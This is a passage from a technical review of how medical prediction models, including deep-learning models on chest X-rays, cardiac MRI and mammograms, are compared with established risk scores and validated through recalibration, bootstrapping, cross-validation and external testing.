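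Siontis and colleagues found five articles that introduced a new cardiovascular score and compared it with versions of the older Framingham score. The new score had the higher AUC in all 12 comparisons. In three later articles that involved a score's developers, their own score also did better. The older score did better in two of the seven articles by entirely independent researchers.

The choice of outcome also matters. In 32 comparisons, only one of the two scores had been developed for the outcome being tested, and that score had the higher AUC in 25 of them. Siontis and colleagues accept that real improvement may explain part of the newer models' advantage.

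The J-CTO score estimates how hard it will be to reopen a completely blocked coronary artery. According to *Performance of the J-CTO score versus other risk scores*, nearly all competing scores had a C-index more than 5% higher than J-CTO's in their own development studies. Across 33 independent comparisons, J-CTO did better in 13 and worse in eight.

Recalibration removes part of the disadvantage. Researchers keep the old score's inputs and weights, and fit two numbers, a and b, to the new patients:

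recalibrated log-odds = a + b × original log-odds

Recalibrating Model B with a = 0 and b = 0.5 changes its 6% predictions to 20% and its 94% predictions to 80%, the same as Model A's. Its net benefit rises from 0.407 to 0.444, but its C-index stays at 0.77 because recalibration doesn't change the order of the patients.

The PCE, the equations behind the ASCVD score, were derived from American data. *Validation and Recalibration of PCE, China-PAR, and PREVENT Models* (2026) tests two ways of adapting them to a Chinese population, using 25,354 men and 6,203 women who had not contributed to the recalibration. Both methods got the average risk about right and gave the same C-index, 0.677 for men and 0.730 for women. But one left the calibration slope at 0.66 for men and 0.63 for women, so its predictions were still too extreme, while the other raised the slopes to 1.01 and 0.94.

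Recalibrating an established score can also remove most of a new model's apparent lead. In *Development of risk models of incident hypertension using machine learning*, a Framingham formula for high blood pressure ranked people about as well as the new models but overestimated their risk. Its net benefit was lower than theirs and fell below zero at higher thresholds. After a simple recalibration, its net benefit came close to that of the best new model. Without recalibration, readers could have mistaken a correctable error for evidence that machine learning leads to better decisions.

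Recalibrating the established score by fitting two numbers to a few hundred patients adds little optimism, and developers can repeat the fit in every bootstrap sample. Recalibration can't improve how the score ranks patients, so a fair comparison of C-indexes still requires data from a hospital that wasn't used to develop either model.

### A chest X-ray model against the ASCVD score

Doctors often can't calculate the ASCVD score because some of the nine inputs are missing from the patient's record. *Deep Learning to Estimate Cardiovascular Risk From Chest Radiographs* (Weiss, Raghu and colleagues, 2024) tested whether an ordinary chest X-ray could replace the score. Their model, CXR CVD-Risk, estimates the ten-year risk of a major cardiovascular event, such as a heart attack or stroke, from one image.

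The team trained the model on X-rays from about 40,000 participants in PLCO, an American cancer-screening trial. An earlier abstract about the model, *Deep Learning to Predict 10-year Cardiovascular Risk from Chest Radiographs*, reports that they used 147,497 images and trained it to predict cardiovascular death. According to the project's code page, circ-ml's *CXR-CVD-Risk*, they trained five networks with randomly chosen settings and kept the two that added independent information.

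The test patients were outpatients aged 50 to 75 at two Boston hospitals. None took a statin, had diabetes or had already had a major cardiovascular event. Neither the X-ray model nor the ASCVD score was developed at these hospitals, so neither had the advantage of being tested on its own cohort. The X-ray model was at a slight disadvantage because the team had trained it to predict deaths but tested it on a wider range of events.

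Of the outpatients, 8,869 had no ASCVD score because inputs were missing, and 2,132 had one. In both groups, Weiss and colleagues compared patients whose X-ray risk was at least 7.5% with the rest and reported an adjusted hazard ratio. An adjusted hazard ratio of 2 means that one group has events at twice the rate of another at any given moment, when patients are alike on other recorded factors. The ratio was 1.73 (95% interval 1.47 to 2.03) in patients without an ASCVD score, after adjustment for risk factors, and 1.88 (1.24 to 2.85) in patients with a score, after adjustment for the score itself.

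The 1.88 is good evidence that the X-ray holds information that the ASCVD score lacks. But it comes from a model containing both, so it doesn't show that the X-ray model is better than the score. Su and Liblik's summary in *Chest radiograph deep-learning model for cardiac event risk estimation* gives the figures for a direct comparison in the 2,132 patients, 102 of whom had an event.

| At a threshold of 7.5% | X-ray model | ASCVD score |
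|---|---|---|
| Patients above the threshold | 787 | 782 |
| Events among them | 60 (7.6%) | 68 (8.7%) |
| Events among the other patients | 42 (3.1%) | 34 (2.5%) |
| Hazard ratio, above against below | 2.77 (1.87 to 4.11) | 3.88 (2.57 to 5.85) |
| Net benefit | 0.0005 | 0.0047 |

The event counts and net benefits follow from the published percentages. For the X-ray model, net benefit is 60/2,132 − 727/2,132 × 0.081, where 0.081 is 7.5% divided by 92.5%. Treating all 2,132 patients would give −0.029, which is worse than either model. The X-ray model is barely better than treating nobody. With the ASCVD score, doctors would have treated five fewer people than with the X-ray model, but eight more of those who went on to have an event.

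The eight-event gap could be due to chance. Healio's *Chest X-ray AI analysis potentially predicts ASCVD risk* (2024) reports that the two models agreed on statin eligibility for 69.7% of patients, so they disagreed on about 645. If those patients had events at the cohort's average rate, they would have about 31 in total, and a random split between the two sides would often produce a gap that large. The two models also ranked patients about equally well in the earlier abstract, with C-indexes of 0.64 for the X-ray model and 0.65 for the ASCVD score (p = 0.48) in 2,401 patients.

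The commentary *Is Artificial Intelligence Coming for Your Job?* (Crawford, 2024) describes the X-ray model's net benefit as somewhat higher than the ASCVD score's, but the counts at the 7.5% threshold show a lower net benefit for the X-ray model. The commentary may refer to other thresholds or to a calculation that allows for incomplete follow-up.

Poor calibration explains why the X-ray model's net benefit is so close to zero. Treating a group has zero net benefit when its event rate equals the threshold, and only 7.6% of the patients above the 7.5% threshold had an event. All of these patients had a predicted risk of at least 7.5%, and many must have had a much higher one, so the model overestimated their risk. The ASCVD score probably overestimated risk here too, and recalibrating both models would make the comparison fairer.

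### Why a hazard ratio of 1.88 may change few decisions

A simplified calculation shows how far a hazard ratio of 1.88 could move patients across the 7.5% threshold. It assumes that the X-ray model puts 37% of patients above the threshold regardless of their ASCVD score, and that the ratio of ten-year risks is also 1.88.

| Risk from the ASCVD score | Risk if the X-ray result is high | Risk if the X-ray result is low | Can the X-ray change the decision? |
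|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 4.3% | 2.3% | no |
| 6% | 8.5% | 4.5% | yes, a high result leads to treatment |
| 9% | 12.8% | 6.8% | yes, a low result avoids treatment |
| 20% | 28.4% | 15.1% | no |

The X-ray can change the doctor's decision only for patients whose ASCVD risk is between about 5% and 10%.

Statistical significance adds little here, because it depends on the number of patients as well as the size of the effect. Even with a highly significant unadjusted ratio of 2.77, the X-ray model has modest accuracy. It put 59% of the patients who had an event above the threshold, along with 36% of those who didn't. Dressler (2024), in *Can routine chest x-ray predict risk for adverse cardiac events?*, interprets the hazard ratio of 1.88 as "substantial predictive ability", but a hazard ratio can't establish that. Comparing the net benefit of a formula that combines the ASCVD score and the X-ray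 with that of the ASCVD score alone would give better evidence.

The case for using the model is stronger in patients who have no ASCVD score. It put 47.9% of them above the threshold, and 11.8% of those above it had an event within ten years. That gives a net benefit of about 0.022, and Crawford reports that the model did better than treating everyone or treating nobody. A stricter comparison would be with a formula that uses only age and sex, which even incomplete records normally contain. Weiss and colleagues suggest using only X-rays that patients have already had, not ordering new ones to estimate heart risk.

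### Heart scans and the REVEAL score

Alabed and colleagues compared an image model with REVEAL, a clinical score for pulmonary arterial hypertension, the form of pulmonary hypertension that arises in the small arteries of the lungs. REVEAL estimates the risk of death within a year from results such as pressures measured through a catheter, blood tests and walking distance.

All 723 patients had a heart scan at one centre in Sheffield, before treatment and within 14 days of diagnosis. Alabed and colleagues trained their model on 516 of them and held back 207, of whom about 10% (roughly 21 patients) died within a year.

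| Cox model | C-index (95% interval) | AIC |
|---|---|---|
| Image model | 0.70 (0.59 to 0.81) | 204 |
| Five standard MRI measurements | 0.70 (0.60 to 0.80) | 211 |
| REVEAL | 0.71 (0.61 to 0.81) | 203 |
| REVEAL + image model | 0.76 (0.67 to 0.85) | 197 |
| REVEAL + MRI measurements | 0.78 (0.70 to 0.86) | 205 |
| REVEAL + MRI measurements + image model | 0.83 (0.76 to 0.90) | 193 |

The image model alone ranked patients about as well as REVEAL. Adding it to REVEAL raised the C-index from 0.71 to 0.76 (p = 0.003). This is the study's most reliable sign that the scans add prognostic information to REVEAL, because a combination of only two inputs has little room to overfit.

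The 0.83 is much less reliable, because the researchers appear to have fitted and scored the combined models on the same 207 patients. The AIC values in the table, all close to 200, support this. The AIC measures how well a model fits, with a penalty for each input, and lower is better. A Cox model with no inputs would have an AIC of about 222 with 21 deaths among 207 patients, but over 600 with 50 deaths among 516.

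The largest model therefore has seven inputs for about 21 deaths, or three deaths per input, and 0.83 is its apparent performance. Alabed and colleagues had calculated that developing a model with seven inputs would take 420 patients. Adding the five MRI measurements to REVEAL raised the C-index by 0.07 but made the AIC slightly worse, which also casts doubt on those measurements.

Bootstrapping would help here and would take seconds. The researchers trained the image model on other patients, so they could keep it frozen and refit only the Cox regression in each bootstrap sample. The corrected C-index might still be slightly too high, since Iba and colleagues found that some optimism remained at three events per predictor.

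The comparison also favours the image model because it was developed on data from the same centre and scanner as the test patients, whereas REVEAL was developed from a separate registry. The researchers adapted REVEAL by replacing its six-minute walk with a different walking test. They compared the models by C-index, AIC and significance tests, but not by calibration or net benefit, so the study doesn't show whether using the image model would change any patient's treatment.

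REVEAL doesn't directly apply to 4Dsurvival's London patients, because its developers designed it for newly diagnosed pulmonary arterial hypertension and these patients had pulmonary hypertension caused by long-standing blood clots. Surgeons can remove such clots, which changes the outlook for patients who have the operation. REVEAL might still rank the London patients reasonably well, but researchers would have to check that and recalibrate its one-year risks before comparing 4Dsurvival with it. The combined model that Bello and colleagues fitted shares some of REVEAL's inputs, such as walking distance, but takes its weights from the London cohort. It can therefore show whether heart motion adds to those measurements, but not whether 4Dsurvival predicts better than a score that doctors use.

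### Inherited heart disease and breast cancer

Hypertrophic cardiomyopathy, a thickening of the heart muscle that is usually inherited, can cause sudden death. Doctors use the HCM Risk-SCD score to help decide which patients should have an implanted defibrillator, a device that can stop a dangerous heart rhythm. *Non-Echocardiographic Evaluation of Hypertrophic Cardiomyopathy*, a 2026 review, cites machine-learning models with an AUC of 0.830 for cardiovascular events, compared with 0.717 for a Cox regression and 0.720 for HCM Risk-SCD.

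The outcome puts HCM Risk-SCD at a disadvantage because its developers built it to predict sudden cardiac death, not cardiovascular events in general. *Predictors of long-term outcomes in hypertrophic cardiomyopathy*, a 2026 study of 2,750 patients at 44 sites, also notes that current guidelines predict only sudden death. A fair test would compare both models on sudden death, then compare the new model on cardiovascular events with a model built to predict them. The 0.113 lead over the Cox regression is harder to dismiss, but it could include uncorrected optimism.

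In breast cancer, image models outperform clinical factors more clearly. *AI image analysis as the basis for risk-stratified screening* describes a Swedish study in which breast density, age and body mass index gave an AUC of 0.63 for cancer within three years. Adding family history and hormone treatment raised the AUC only to 0.64, and then adding image markers of lumps and calcium deposits raised it to 0.71.

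Some of that gain may come from detecting cancers that were already present. The markers came from software for finding existing tumours, and a cancer diagnosed a year after a mammogram may already have been faintly visible on it. A marker that detects existing cancers could help doctors decide who needs another scan now, but it would be less useful for choosing who should take a preventive drug for years.

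Longer forecasts avoid much of this problem. *Predicting short- to long-term breast cancer risk from longitudinal mammographic screening history* (2025) presents a network that compares a woman's successive mammograms and also uses traditional risk factors. Its ten-year AUC was 0.80 (0.78 to 0.82), higher than traditional risk models achieved. But this comparison used the developers' own cohort of 9,133 women, which gave the network an advantage. The developers also tested it on an outside dataset from Sweden.

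A large external cohort doesn't make up for comparing a model with the wrong alternative. Jiang, Bennett and Colditz (2025), in *Validation of a Dynamic Risk Prediction Model Incorporating Prior Mammograms*, tested an image model on 206,929 women in a Canadian screening programme. They found that adding earlier mammograms improved on using a single one, and that accuracy was consistent across racial and ethnic groups. This supports the use of earlier images, but a clinic that relies on a questionnaire-based score would still need a comparison with that score.

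The way researchers select patients also limits which comparisons are possible. *Breast cancer risk assessment for screening* (Tendero, Larroza and colleagues, 2025) compared clinical data, mammogram features and a combination of the two in 2,193 women. The researchers selected 418 women who developed cancer and 1,775 who did not, so the cancer rate was 19%, far higher than in an ordinary screening programme. Researchers can still compare the three models by AUC, which doesn't depend on the cancer rate, but they would have to reweight the women to match the real rate before comparing calibration or net benefit.

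## Whether bootstrapping must come before external testing

Doctors at other hospitals can't rely on an image model until someone has tested it on patients like theirs. The argument for bootstrapping the model before that test has five parts:

- Apparent performance says almost nothing about a flexible model.
- Outside cohorts are scarce, and a cohort that prompts changes to the model becomes development data.
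- Nobody can interpret a drop in accuracy at another hospital without a corrected baseline.
- Refitting exposes an unstable model before other hospitals spend effort on it.
- Bootstrapping is the right internal method because it uses every patient.

Each part is at least partly true, but most are reasons for internal validation of some kind. Only the one about unstable models favours bootstrapping over cross-validation.

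### What apparent performance shows

A network that memorises its development patients has an apparent C-index of 1 whatever its true accuracy, so a high apparent C-index is almost no evidence that a model is accurate. A low one is more informative, because training picks the weights that best fit the development patients, and a model that still ranks them badly will rarely do better on new patients. For example, the volume model in the 4Dsurvival study had an apparent C-index of 0.60, so readers could see that it was weak before anyone corrected the figure for optimism.

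*Robust radiomics*, a review of guidelines for models built from measured image features, recommends limiting apparent validation to proof-of-principle studies on small datasets. But apparent performance is least reliable on small datasets, so even there it shows little more than that the features can fit the outcome. In *Clinical predictions using artificial intelligence in neurosurgery and its subspecialties*, Ghimire, Chari and colleagues (2026) reviewed 1,063 studies and found that 161 (15%) reported only apparent performance.

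All this is a good reason to want another performance estimate. It doesn't settle whether bootstrapping must come before external testing, because an external test would also replace the apparent estimate.

### Why outside patients are hard to replace

An external test of a survival model needs at least 200 events, according to *Applications of artificial intelligence in non–small cell lung cancer*. At the death rate in the 4Dsurvival cohort, that means about 710 patients. The London centre took more than 13 years to collect 302. At that pace, a second hospital would need over 30 years. Several hospitals could pool their patients, but they would first have to agree on how to share scans and define the outcome.

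*A systematic review of machine learning approaches for MRI-based brain tumor analysis* found external validation in only 40 of 213 studies. Most of the 40 used a second public dataset, in some cases a later edition of the benchmark that had supplied the training images. Few tested their models on patients from independent hospitals. Demircioğlu (2026) notes in *Measuring the optimistic bias of cross-validation in radiomics* that independent data are often unavailable.

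Developers can unknowingly bias an external test by tuning their model on the external cohort. Suppose a network has a C-index of 0.68 at a second hospital, and its developers then produce ten revised versions. None is really better, but their scores on that cohort vary by chance, with a standard deviation of 0.02. The best of ten such scores is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so the winning version will score about 0.71. If the developers report that figure as external validation, they will overstate the model's performance by about 0.03. The lung cancer review lists tuning on the external set as a common pitfall, along with recalculating the image normalisation from both cohorts together. Wang and colleagues made a similar mistake when they chose their algorithm partly by its results in the two outside cohorts.

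Developers can add the outside cohort's data to the development cohort and build a better model, but they then need a third hospital to test it. It is best to find overfitting while only the original patients are involved, which is an argument for doing internal validation first. Out-of-bag scoring and cross-validation preserve the outside cohort for testing as well as Harrell's correction does, and they do it better when the network memorises its training data.

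### Reading a drop at another hospital

Suppose a network has 4Dsurvival's published C-indices of 0.86 (apparent) and 0.75 (corrected), and scores 0.68 in an external test. The 0.68 is invented, as no such test exists.

Without the bootstrap correction, the team knows only that the C-index fell by 0.18. It might blame the second hospital's scanner and spend a year making the two sets of images more alike. With the correction, the team can attribute 0.11 of the drop to optimism, which would also have appeared in new patients at the first hospital. That leaves 0.07 for the change of hospital to explain, and the team could divide that further with a benchmark for case mix.

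Even the 0.07 drop may be due to chance. If the second hospital supplied 120 patients, 34 of whom died, the confidence interval for the C-index there would be about 0.2 wide. Allowing for the uncertainty in the 0.75 as well, the true drop could be anywhere from −0.04 to 0.18. With 200 deaths, the range would narrow to between 0.01 and 0.13, and the team could be fairly confident that some of the drop was real.

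The interpretation also depends on an accurate baseline. Harrell's correction probably leaves some optimism in the estimate for a network like this one, so suppose out-of-bag scoring gives 0.69.

| Internal figure | C-index | Drop to 0.68 | Likely conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apparent | 0.86 | 0.18 | the network fails at other hospitals |
| Harrell's correction | 0.75 | 0.07 | it overfitted and also lost some accuracy in the move |
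| Out-of-bag (invented) | 0.69 | 0.01 | it works about as well there as at home, and was never better than 0.69 |

An overfitted network needs more patients or a simpler design, whereas one that loses accuracy on external data may need recalibration or training images from more scanners. A team that trusted the 0.75 could look for a scanner problem that doesn't exist.

The claim that "nobody can interpret a drop" in performance is still too strong. A hospital deciding whether to use the network needs to know how well it performs on the hospital's own patients and how that compares with the established risk score on the same patients. The internal baseline matters to whoever has to repair the model.

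The baseline does not have to come first either. Bootstrapping uses only the development cohort, so the team could run it after the external test and get the same 0.75. One practical reason to do it earlier is that a team that already has a disappointing external result of 0.68 can try several internal methods and publish whichever gives the smallest drop from internal to external performance.

### Unstable models

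An external test evaluates one finished network, so it can't show that a second network, trained by the same procedure on other patients, would have given many of the same people a different predicted risk.

The order matters because refitting can show that a model's predictions are unstable. If a patient's predicted risk runs from 10% to 60% across the refitted networks, the developers will probably average several networks, simplify the design or collect data from more patients. Each of those steps produces a new model, so an external test of the old one would have been wasted. The 4Dsurvival bootstrap took 131 hours on one computing cluster, whereas a test at another hospital takes scans, years of follow-up and the time of people who had no part in building the model.

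Bootstrapping estimates how much a model would vary between cohorts better than five-fold cross-validation does, because each cross-validation training set contains 80% of the same cohort and the resulting models are too similar. For a simple average, if σ² is the variance between patients and n is the size of the cohort, the average of a random 80% of the cohort has a variance of σ²/(0.8n) − σ²/n, or 0.25σ²/n, around the full average. The average of a bootstrap sample has a variance of σ²/n, which is about what a new cohort of the same size would give. Cross-validation results therefore spread only half as widely as they should. Networks are more complicated than averages, but the direction of the error is the same.

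The advantage holds only if developers use out-of-bag predictions, because memorising the training images also hides instability. They also have to decide beforehand how much variation is too much.

### Every patient counts, in cross-validation too

Compared with a single random split, bootstrapping does use every patient. Collins and colleagues compared the two methods in samples of different sizes from their 20,207 trauma patients. With 200 patients and a 70:30 split, developers train on 140 and test on 60, of whom about nine would have died. In the small samples, the test C-index varied widely and was, on average, well below that of a model fitted to all the data. The bootstrap-corrected figures were the closest to that model's performance. Researchers who use a split may also be tempted to divide the patients again until they like the result.

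Cross-validation has none of these weaknesses, since the final model trains on the whole cohort and every patient contributes to the score. Collins and colleagues write that cross-validation will often perform comparably to the bootstrap. The argument therefore rules out a small random split but does not settle the choice between bootstrapping and cross-validation.

Regression modellers can also use the bootstrap to adjust their model. If the corrected calibration slope is 0.90, they can multiply every predictor's weight by 0.90, which pulls extreme predictions back towards the average.

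### Can a good external test replace internal validation?

Critics of the fixed order point out that a sound external test measures a model's performance correctly whatever the developers did before it. *PROBAST+AI* (Moons, Damen and colleagues, 2025), the standard checklist for judging prediction-model studies, supports them by separating the quality of a model's development from the risk of bias in its evaluation. It compares a model to a drug or device, which a company manufactures once and others can evaluate many times. A careful evaluation of a badly built model can still deserve confidence. If a network with no internal validation reaches 0.78 on 700 patients at another hospital, 0.78 is a good estimate of its performance there.

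A model's performance in one external test may not hold at the next centre. *Machine Learning for Intraoperative Bleeding Prediction in Patients Undergoing Surgery* describes a model, not based on images, whose AUC was 0.85 in internal validation and 0.80 in its developers' external test. When another group tested it at centres in several countries, the AUC was 0.63.

A second reply is that most models never get an external test, so readers have only the internal estimate and need it to be unbiased.

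An external test could show that internal validation was unnecessary. The bootstrapped eye-tumour model ranked external patients about as well as its corrected AUC predicted, so a team that skipped the bootstrap would have reached the same conclusion about how well the model ranks patients. But developers can't know in advance whether the bootstrap will prove unnecessary, and a week of computing costs less than a failed study at three hospitals.

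### Large cohorts, memorising networks and computing time

Developers with plenty of patients may not need resampling. Collins and colleagues note that in very large datasets apparent performance is close to true performance. They also accept a single split for deep networks that take too much computation to refit, provided both parts are very large. Moons and colleagues let assessors change a high risk-of-bias rating to a low one if the developers used a large dataset and some form of internal validation.

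Whether a cohort is large enough to do without the bootstrap depends on the number of events and on how flexible the model is. Coley and colleagues had millions of visits but few suicides, and Harrell's correction still failed, although cross-validation worked. Image cohorts are rarely close to that size, so this objection is sound but applies to few of them. A hospital network with 20,000 scans and 2,000 deaths could hold back a fifth of its patients, test on 400 deaths and skip the bootstrap.

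The bias that arises when networks memorise their training data is more serious because it particularly affects image models. But out-of-bag scoring removes it without extra computation, so the bias is no reason to skip internal validation.

Computing time is the remaining practical objection. If one training run takes an hour and each refit needs a search like 4Dsurvival's, with about 300 runs plus a final one, each refit takes about 301 hours of computing.

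| Method | Training runs | Time on one processor |
|---|---|---|
| 100 bootstrap samples | 30,100 | 3.4 years |
| Nested cross-validation, five outer folds | 1,505 | 63 days |
| Nested cross-validation, eight processors | 1,505 | 8 days |

Eight days is a reasonable time to spend on a model that might guide treatment. Developers can shorten this further by running a smaller search or freezing an encoder that other researchers trained on other patients.

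Ordinary cross-validation would take even less computation, and Demircioğlu cites a comparison by Wainer and Cawley, who concluded that "for all practical purposes" it did not differ from nested cross-validation. Their datasets had more cases than features, however, while image-feature datasets usually have more features than cases. One of the 32 that Demircioğlu assembled to measure the bias has 11,165 features for 187 patients. With so many features, developers have far more chances to find a combination that fits the folds by luck, so nested cross-validation is the safer choice.

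### Repeated testing at each hospital

Some statisticians doubt that a single external test should be decisive, whether it comes before or after bootstrapping. Collins and colleagues want a separate test in every population and periodic checks afterwards, because predicted risks become less accurate over time. One remedy they mention is temporal recalibration, in which developers estimate predictor effects from all their data but baseline risk from only the most recent years.

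The developers' corrected C-index is useful even if every hospital tests the model on its own patients, because it helps hospitals decide which models to test. Collins and colleagues count more than 300 models for cardiovascular disease, over 400 for diagnosing chronic lung disease and more than 600 prognostic models for COVID-19. No hospital can test them all, and one that ranked them by apparent performance would start with those that overfitted most.

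Local tests are also small and slow. A hospital can run the model on new scans without showing doctors the results, which Ghimire and colleagues call silent testing. To test predictions of three-year risk of death, it must then wait three years, and it may have a new scanner by then. Old scans with known outcomes are quicker to test but reflect past care. In a rare disease, a hospital with 22 new patients a year and a death rate of 28% would see about six deaths among each year's patients. It could notice that the model predicts twice as many deaths as occur, but it couldn't tell a C-index of 0.75 from one of 0.65. A good internal estimate therefore remains a more precise measure of overfitting, though only local testing can show how differences between hospitals affect the model.

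### Which claims favour bootstrapping

| Claim | Supports internal validation? | Supports bootstrapping in particular? | Does the order matter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apparent performance misleads | yes | no | no, an external test would also replace it |
| Outside patients are scarce | yes | no | yes, changes made after the test use them up |
| A drop needs a baseline | yes, if the baseline is accurate | no, and Harrell's version may be wrong for networks | only slightly, as a team can calculate it later |
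| Refitting reveals instability | yes | yes, it copies the variation between cohorts better | yes |
| Every patient contributes | yes, against a small split | no, cross-validation does the same | no |

Developers with a few hundred patients therefore have two good reasons to finish internal validation before they approach another hospital. They save the outside cohort for a model they no longer intend to change, and they find out whether that model is stable. Neither reason requires bootstrapping. A team could estimate accuracy with nested cross-validation and instability with a modest number of bootstrap refits, or estimate both by scoring one set of refitted networks on out-of-bag patients.

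### What the guidelines ask for

Collins and colleagues go further and reject the idea that a development study should contain an external test at all. They call some journals' policy of refusing to publish new models without one "outdated and misinformed". In their view, it pushes researchers towards whatever second dataset is convenient, or towards a random split presented as an external test. They would have developers use all the available data to build the model, validate it by bootstrapping or cross-validation, and leave external tests to later studies, preferably by independent teams. They say an immediate external test may not be necessary if the cohort is large and represents the intended patients, though most models do eventually need testing on new data. They generally recommend at least 500 bootstrap samples, five times as many as Bello and colleagues drew.

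TRIPOD+AI, the 2024 update of the TRIPOD reporting guideline, covers both regression and machine learning. Researchers who follow it describe every step of model building, including tuning, and name their method of internal validation. They also report performance with confidence intervals and give enough detail for others to run the model on new patients. The guideline addresses only reporting, so a study can comply fully while using a poor method, as long as it describes that method clearly.

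PROBAST+AI is for judging the methods themselves. It has 16 questions about how researchers developed a model and 18 about how they evaluated it. Four of the evaluation questions bear directly on internal validation:

- Did the researchers avoid relying on apparent performance alone?
- If they split the data, is there evidence that nothing leaked from the training part to the test part?
- If they resampled, did they repeat all the development steps each time?
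- Did they measure performance appropriately, for example by calibration and net benefit as well as ranking?

The question about resampling would lead an assessor to flag the study by Feng and colleagues, who don't mention retraining their model. It would not reveal the problem with using Harrell's correction on a network that memorises, because the developers could repeat every step and still score the refitted models on patients used to train them. An assessor would have to notice that overlap unprompted.

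None of the three guidelines makes bootstrapping compulsory. The lung cancer review comes closest to a rule about order, because its advice on external testing tells researchers to finalize the whole pipeline before they open the external data. If there are too few events for a proper external test, it recommends leaving out one hospital at a time.

### Regulators

Published studies contain little information about what evidence regulators accept for these tools. Of the 78 studies in *Uncertainty-Calibrated Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Fetal Ultrasound Plane Classification*, 12 concerned a device with clearance from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) or a CE mark, which allows sale in the European Union. Only four of the 12 reported the results required for the device's approved use, which were its calibration and its accuracy when it may decline to judge uncertain images.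 One of the 12 fully documented both its model and its data. These devices recognise standard views of a fetus, so the evidence applies only indirectly to tools that predict death or heart attack.

Prognostic tools with regulatory clearance are even rarer in the literature. In the neurosurgical review, three of the 1,063 studies reported regulatory clearance or routine use, and none measured whether a model changed patients' care.

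Moons and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the use of prediction models in healthcare is "largely unregulated and non-standardised". They suggest that regulators' clinical reviewers use PROBAST+AI to assess software submitted as a medical device, and name the FDA as one body that might benefit. A regulator who adopted this proposal would object to a submission that reported only apparent performance, but could accept one that used cross-validation or bootstrapping.

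### How often studies comply

Image-based studies often skip external testing, and those that include it often do it weakly. *Performance of magnetic-resonance imaging radiomics in prediction of response after neoadjuvant chemotherapy* covers models that predict how head and neck cancers will respond to chemotherapy given before other treatment. *Image-Based Artificial Intelligence for Predicting Malignant Transformation of Oral Potentially Malignant Disorders* covers models that predict which abnormal patches in the mouth will become cancer. *Multivariable Prognostic Models for Age‐Related Macular Degeneration* covers models for a disease of the retina. The table compares their counts with those for brain tumours and neurosurgery.

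| Field | Studies | Tested on outside or separate data | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain tumours on MRI | 213 | 40 (19%) | mostly a second public dataset |
| Head and neck cancer on MRI | 21 | 3 (14%) | calibration often neglected |
| Abnormal patches in the mouth | 16 | 7 (44%) | only one of the 16 studies was prospective |
| Macular degeneration | 20 | 7 (35%) | some outside cohorts closely resembled the original |
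| Neurosurgery, all data types | 1,063 | 336 (32%) | calibration in only 36% of all studies |

Only a minority of studies use bootstrapping, even for internal validation. In the macular degeneration review, five studies bootstrapped, six cross-validated and two used a random split. The other seven described their method too vaguely to classify. No study in that review recalibrated or updated a model after testing it elsewhere. In neurosurgery, 420 studies (40%) used resampling and 123 (12%) used a random split.

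The most detailed figures on optimism come from *Risk of bias of prognostic models developed using machine learning*, which reviewed 152 cancer models from 62 papers published in 2019. The developers accounted for overfitting and optimism in 52 models (34%) and failed to do so in 84 (55%). The papers gave too little information about the other 16. Only 44 models clearly had a reasonable number of patients with the event, and the developers clearly chose suitable performance measures for only 28. The reviewers judged 84% of the developed models to be at high risk of bias, partly because so many developers had split small samples.

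A companion review, *Methodological conduct of prognostic prediction models developed using machine learning in oncology*, suggests that bootstrapping alone would not have been enough for many of these models. The median number of events per predictor was 8 for regression, 3.4 for other single machine-learning models and 1.7 for ensembles. Iba and colleagues found that Harrell's correction usually left some optimism at 3 to 5 events per predictor, even in regression. The validation cohorts were also small, with a median of 50 events compared with the 200 recommended for survival models.

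Another review from the same period, *Risk of bias in studies on prediction models*, also includes 152 studies, but from all of medicine. Only 19 of them (13%) tested their own new model externally.

Newer reviews give conflicting ratings of quality. *A systematic review of artificial intelligence in radiotherapy associated cardiovascular toxicity* rates 30 of 31 prediction studies at high risk of bias, all because of their analysis. In neurosurgery the figure is 962 of 1,063. But *Radiomics-Based AI for Predicting Neoadjuvant Immunochemotherapy Pathological Response*, which uses PROBAST+AI, finds a high risk of bias in the evaluation of only seven of 23 lung cancer models. Some of this variation must come from the assessors, who decide for themselves how much one bad answer should count, and some comes from the use of different scales. The head and neck studies averaged 81% on a radiomics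 quality score, and most were graded "excellent", although only three of the 21 had an external test.

Reporting is also incomplete. The fetal ultrasound studies followed a median of 64% of TRIPOD+AI. In *Machine learning-based COVID-19 prognostic models lag behind in reporting quality*, the machine-learning studies followed an average of 28% of TRIPOD+AI, while studies of conventional models followed 38% of the older TRIPOD. Readers will often be unable to tell from a paper whether the developers repeated their tuning in every bootstrap sample.

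The pooled results in the neurosurgical review can't establish whether optimism is common. The pooled AUC was 0.86 across all 451 studies that reported one, and also 0.86 in the 241 with external or temporal validation. If optimism were common, the second figure should have been lower, but the comparison involves different models and tasks, and the analysis used one main AUC per study, which need not be the external one. Ghimire and colleagues also found hardly any studies with an AUC below 0.70, a gap consistent with researchers leaving poor results unpublished. To measure optimism, reviewers would need the apparent, internal and external figures for the same model.
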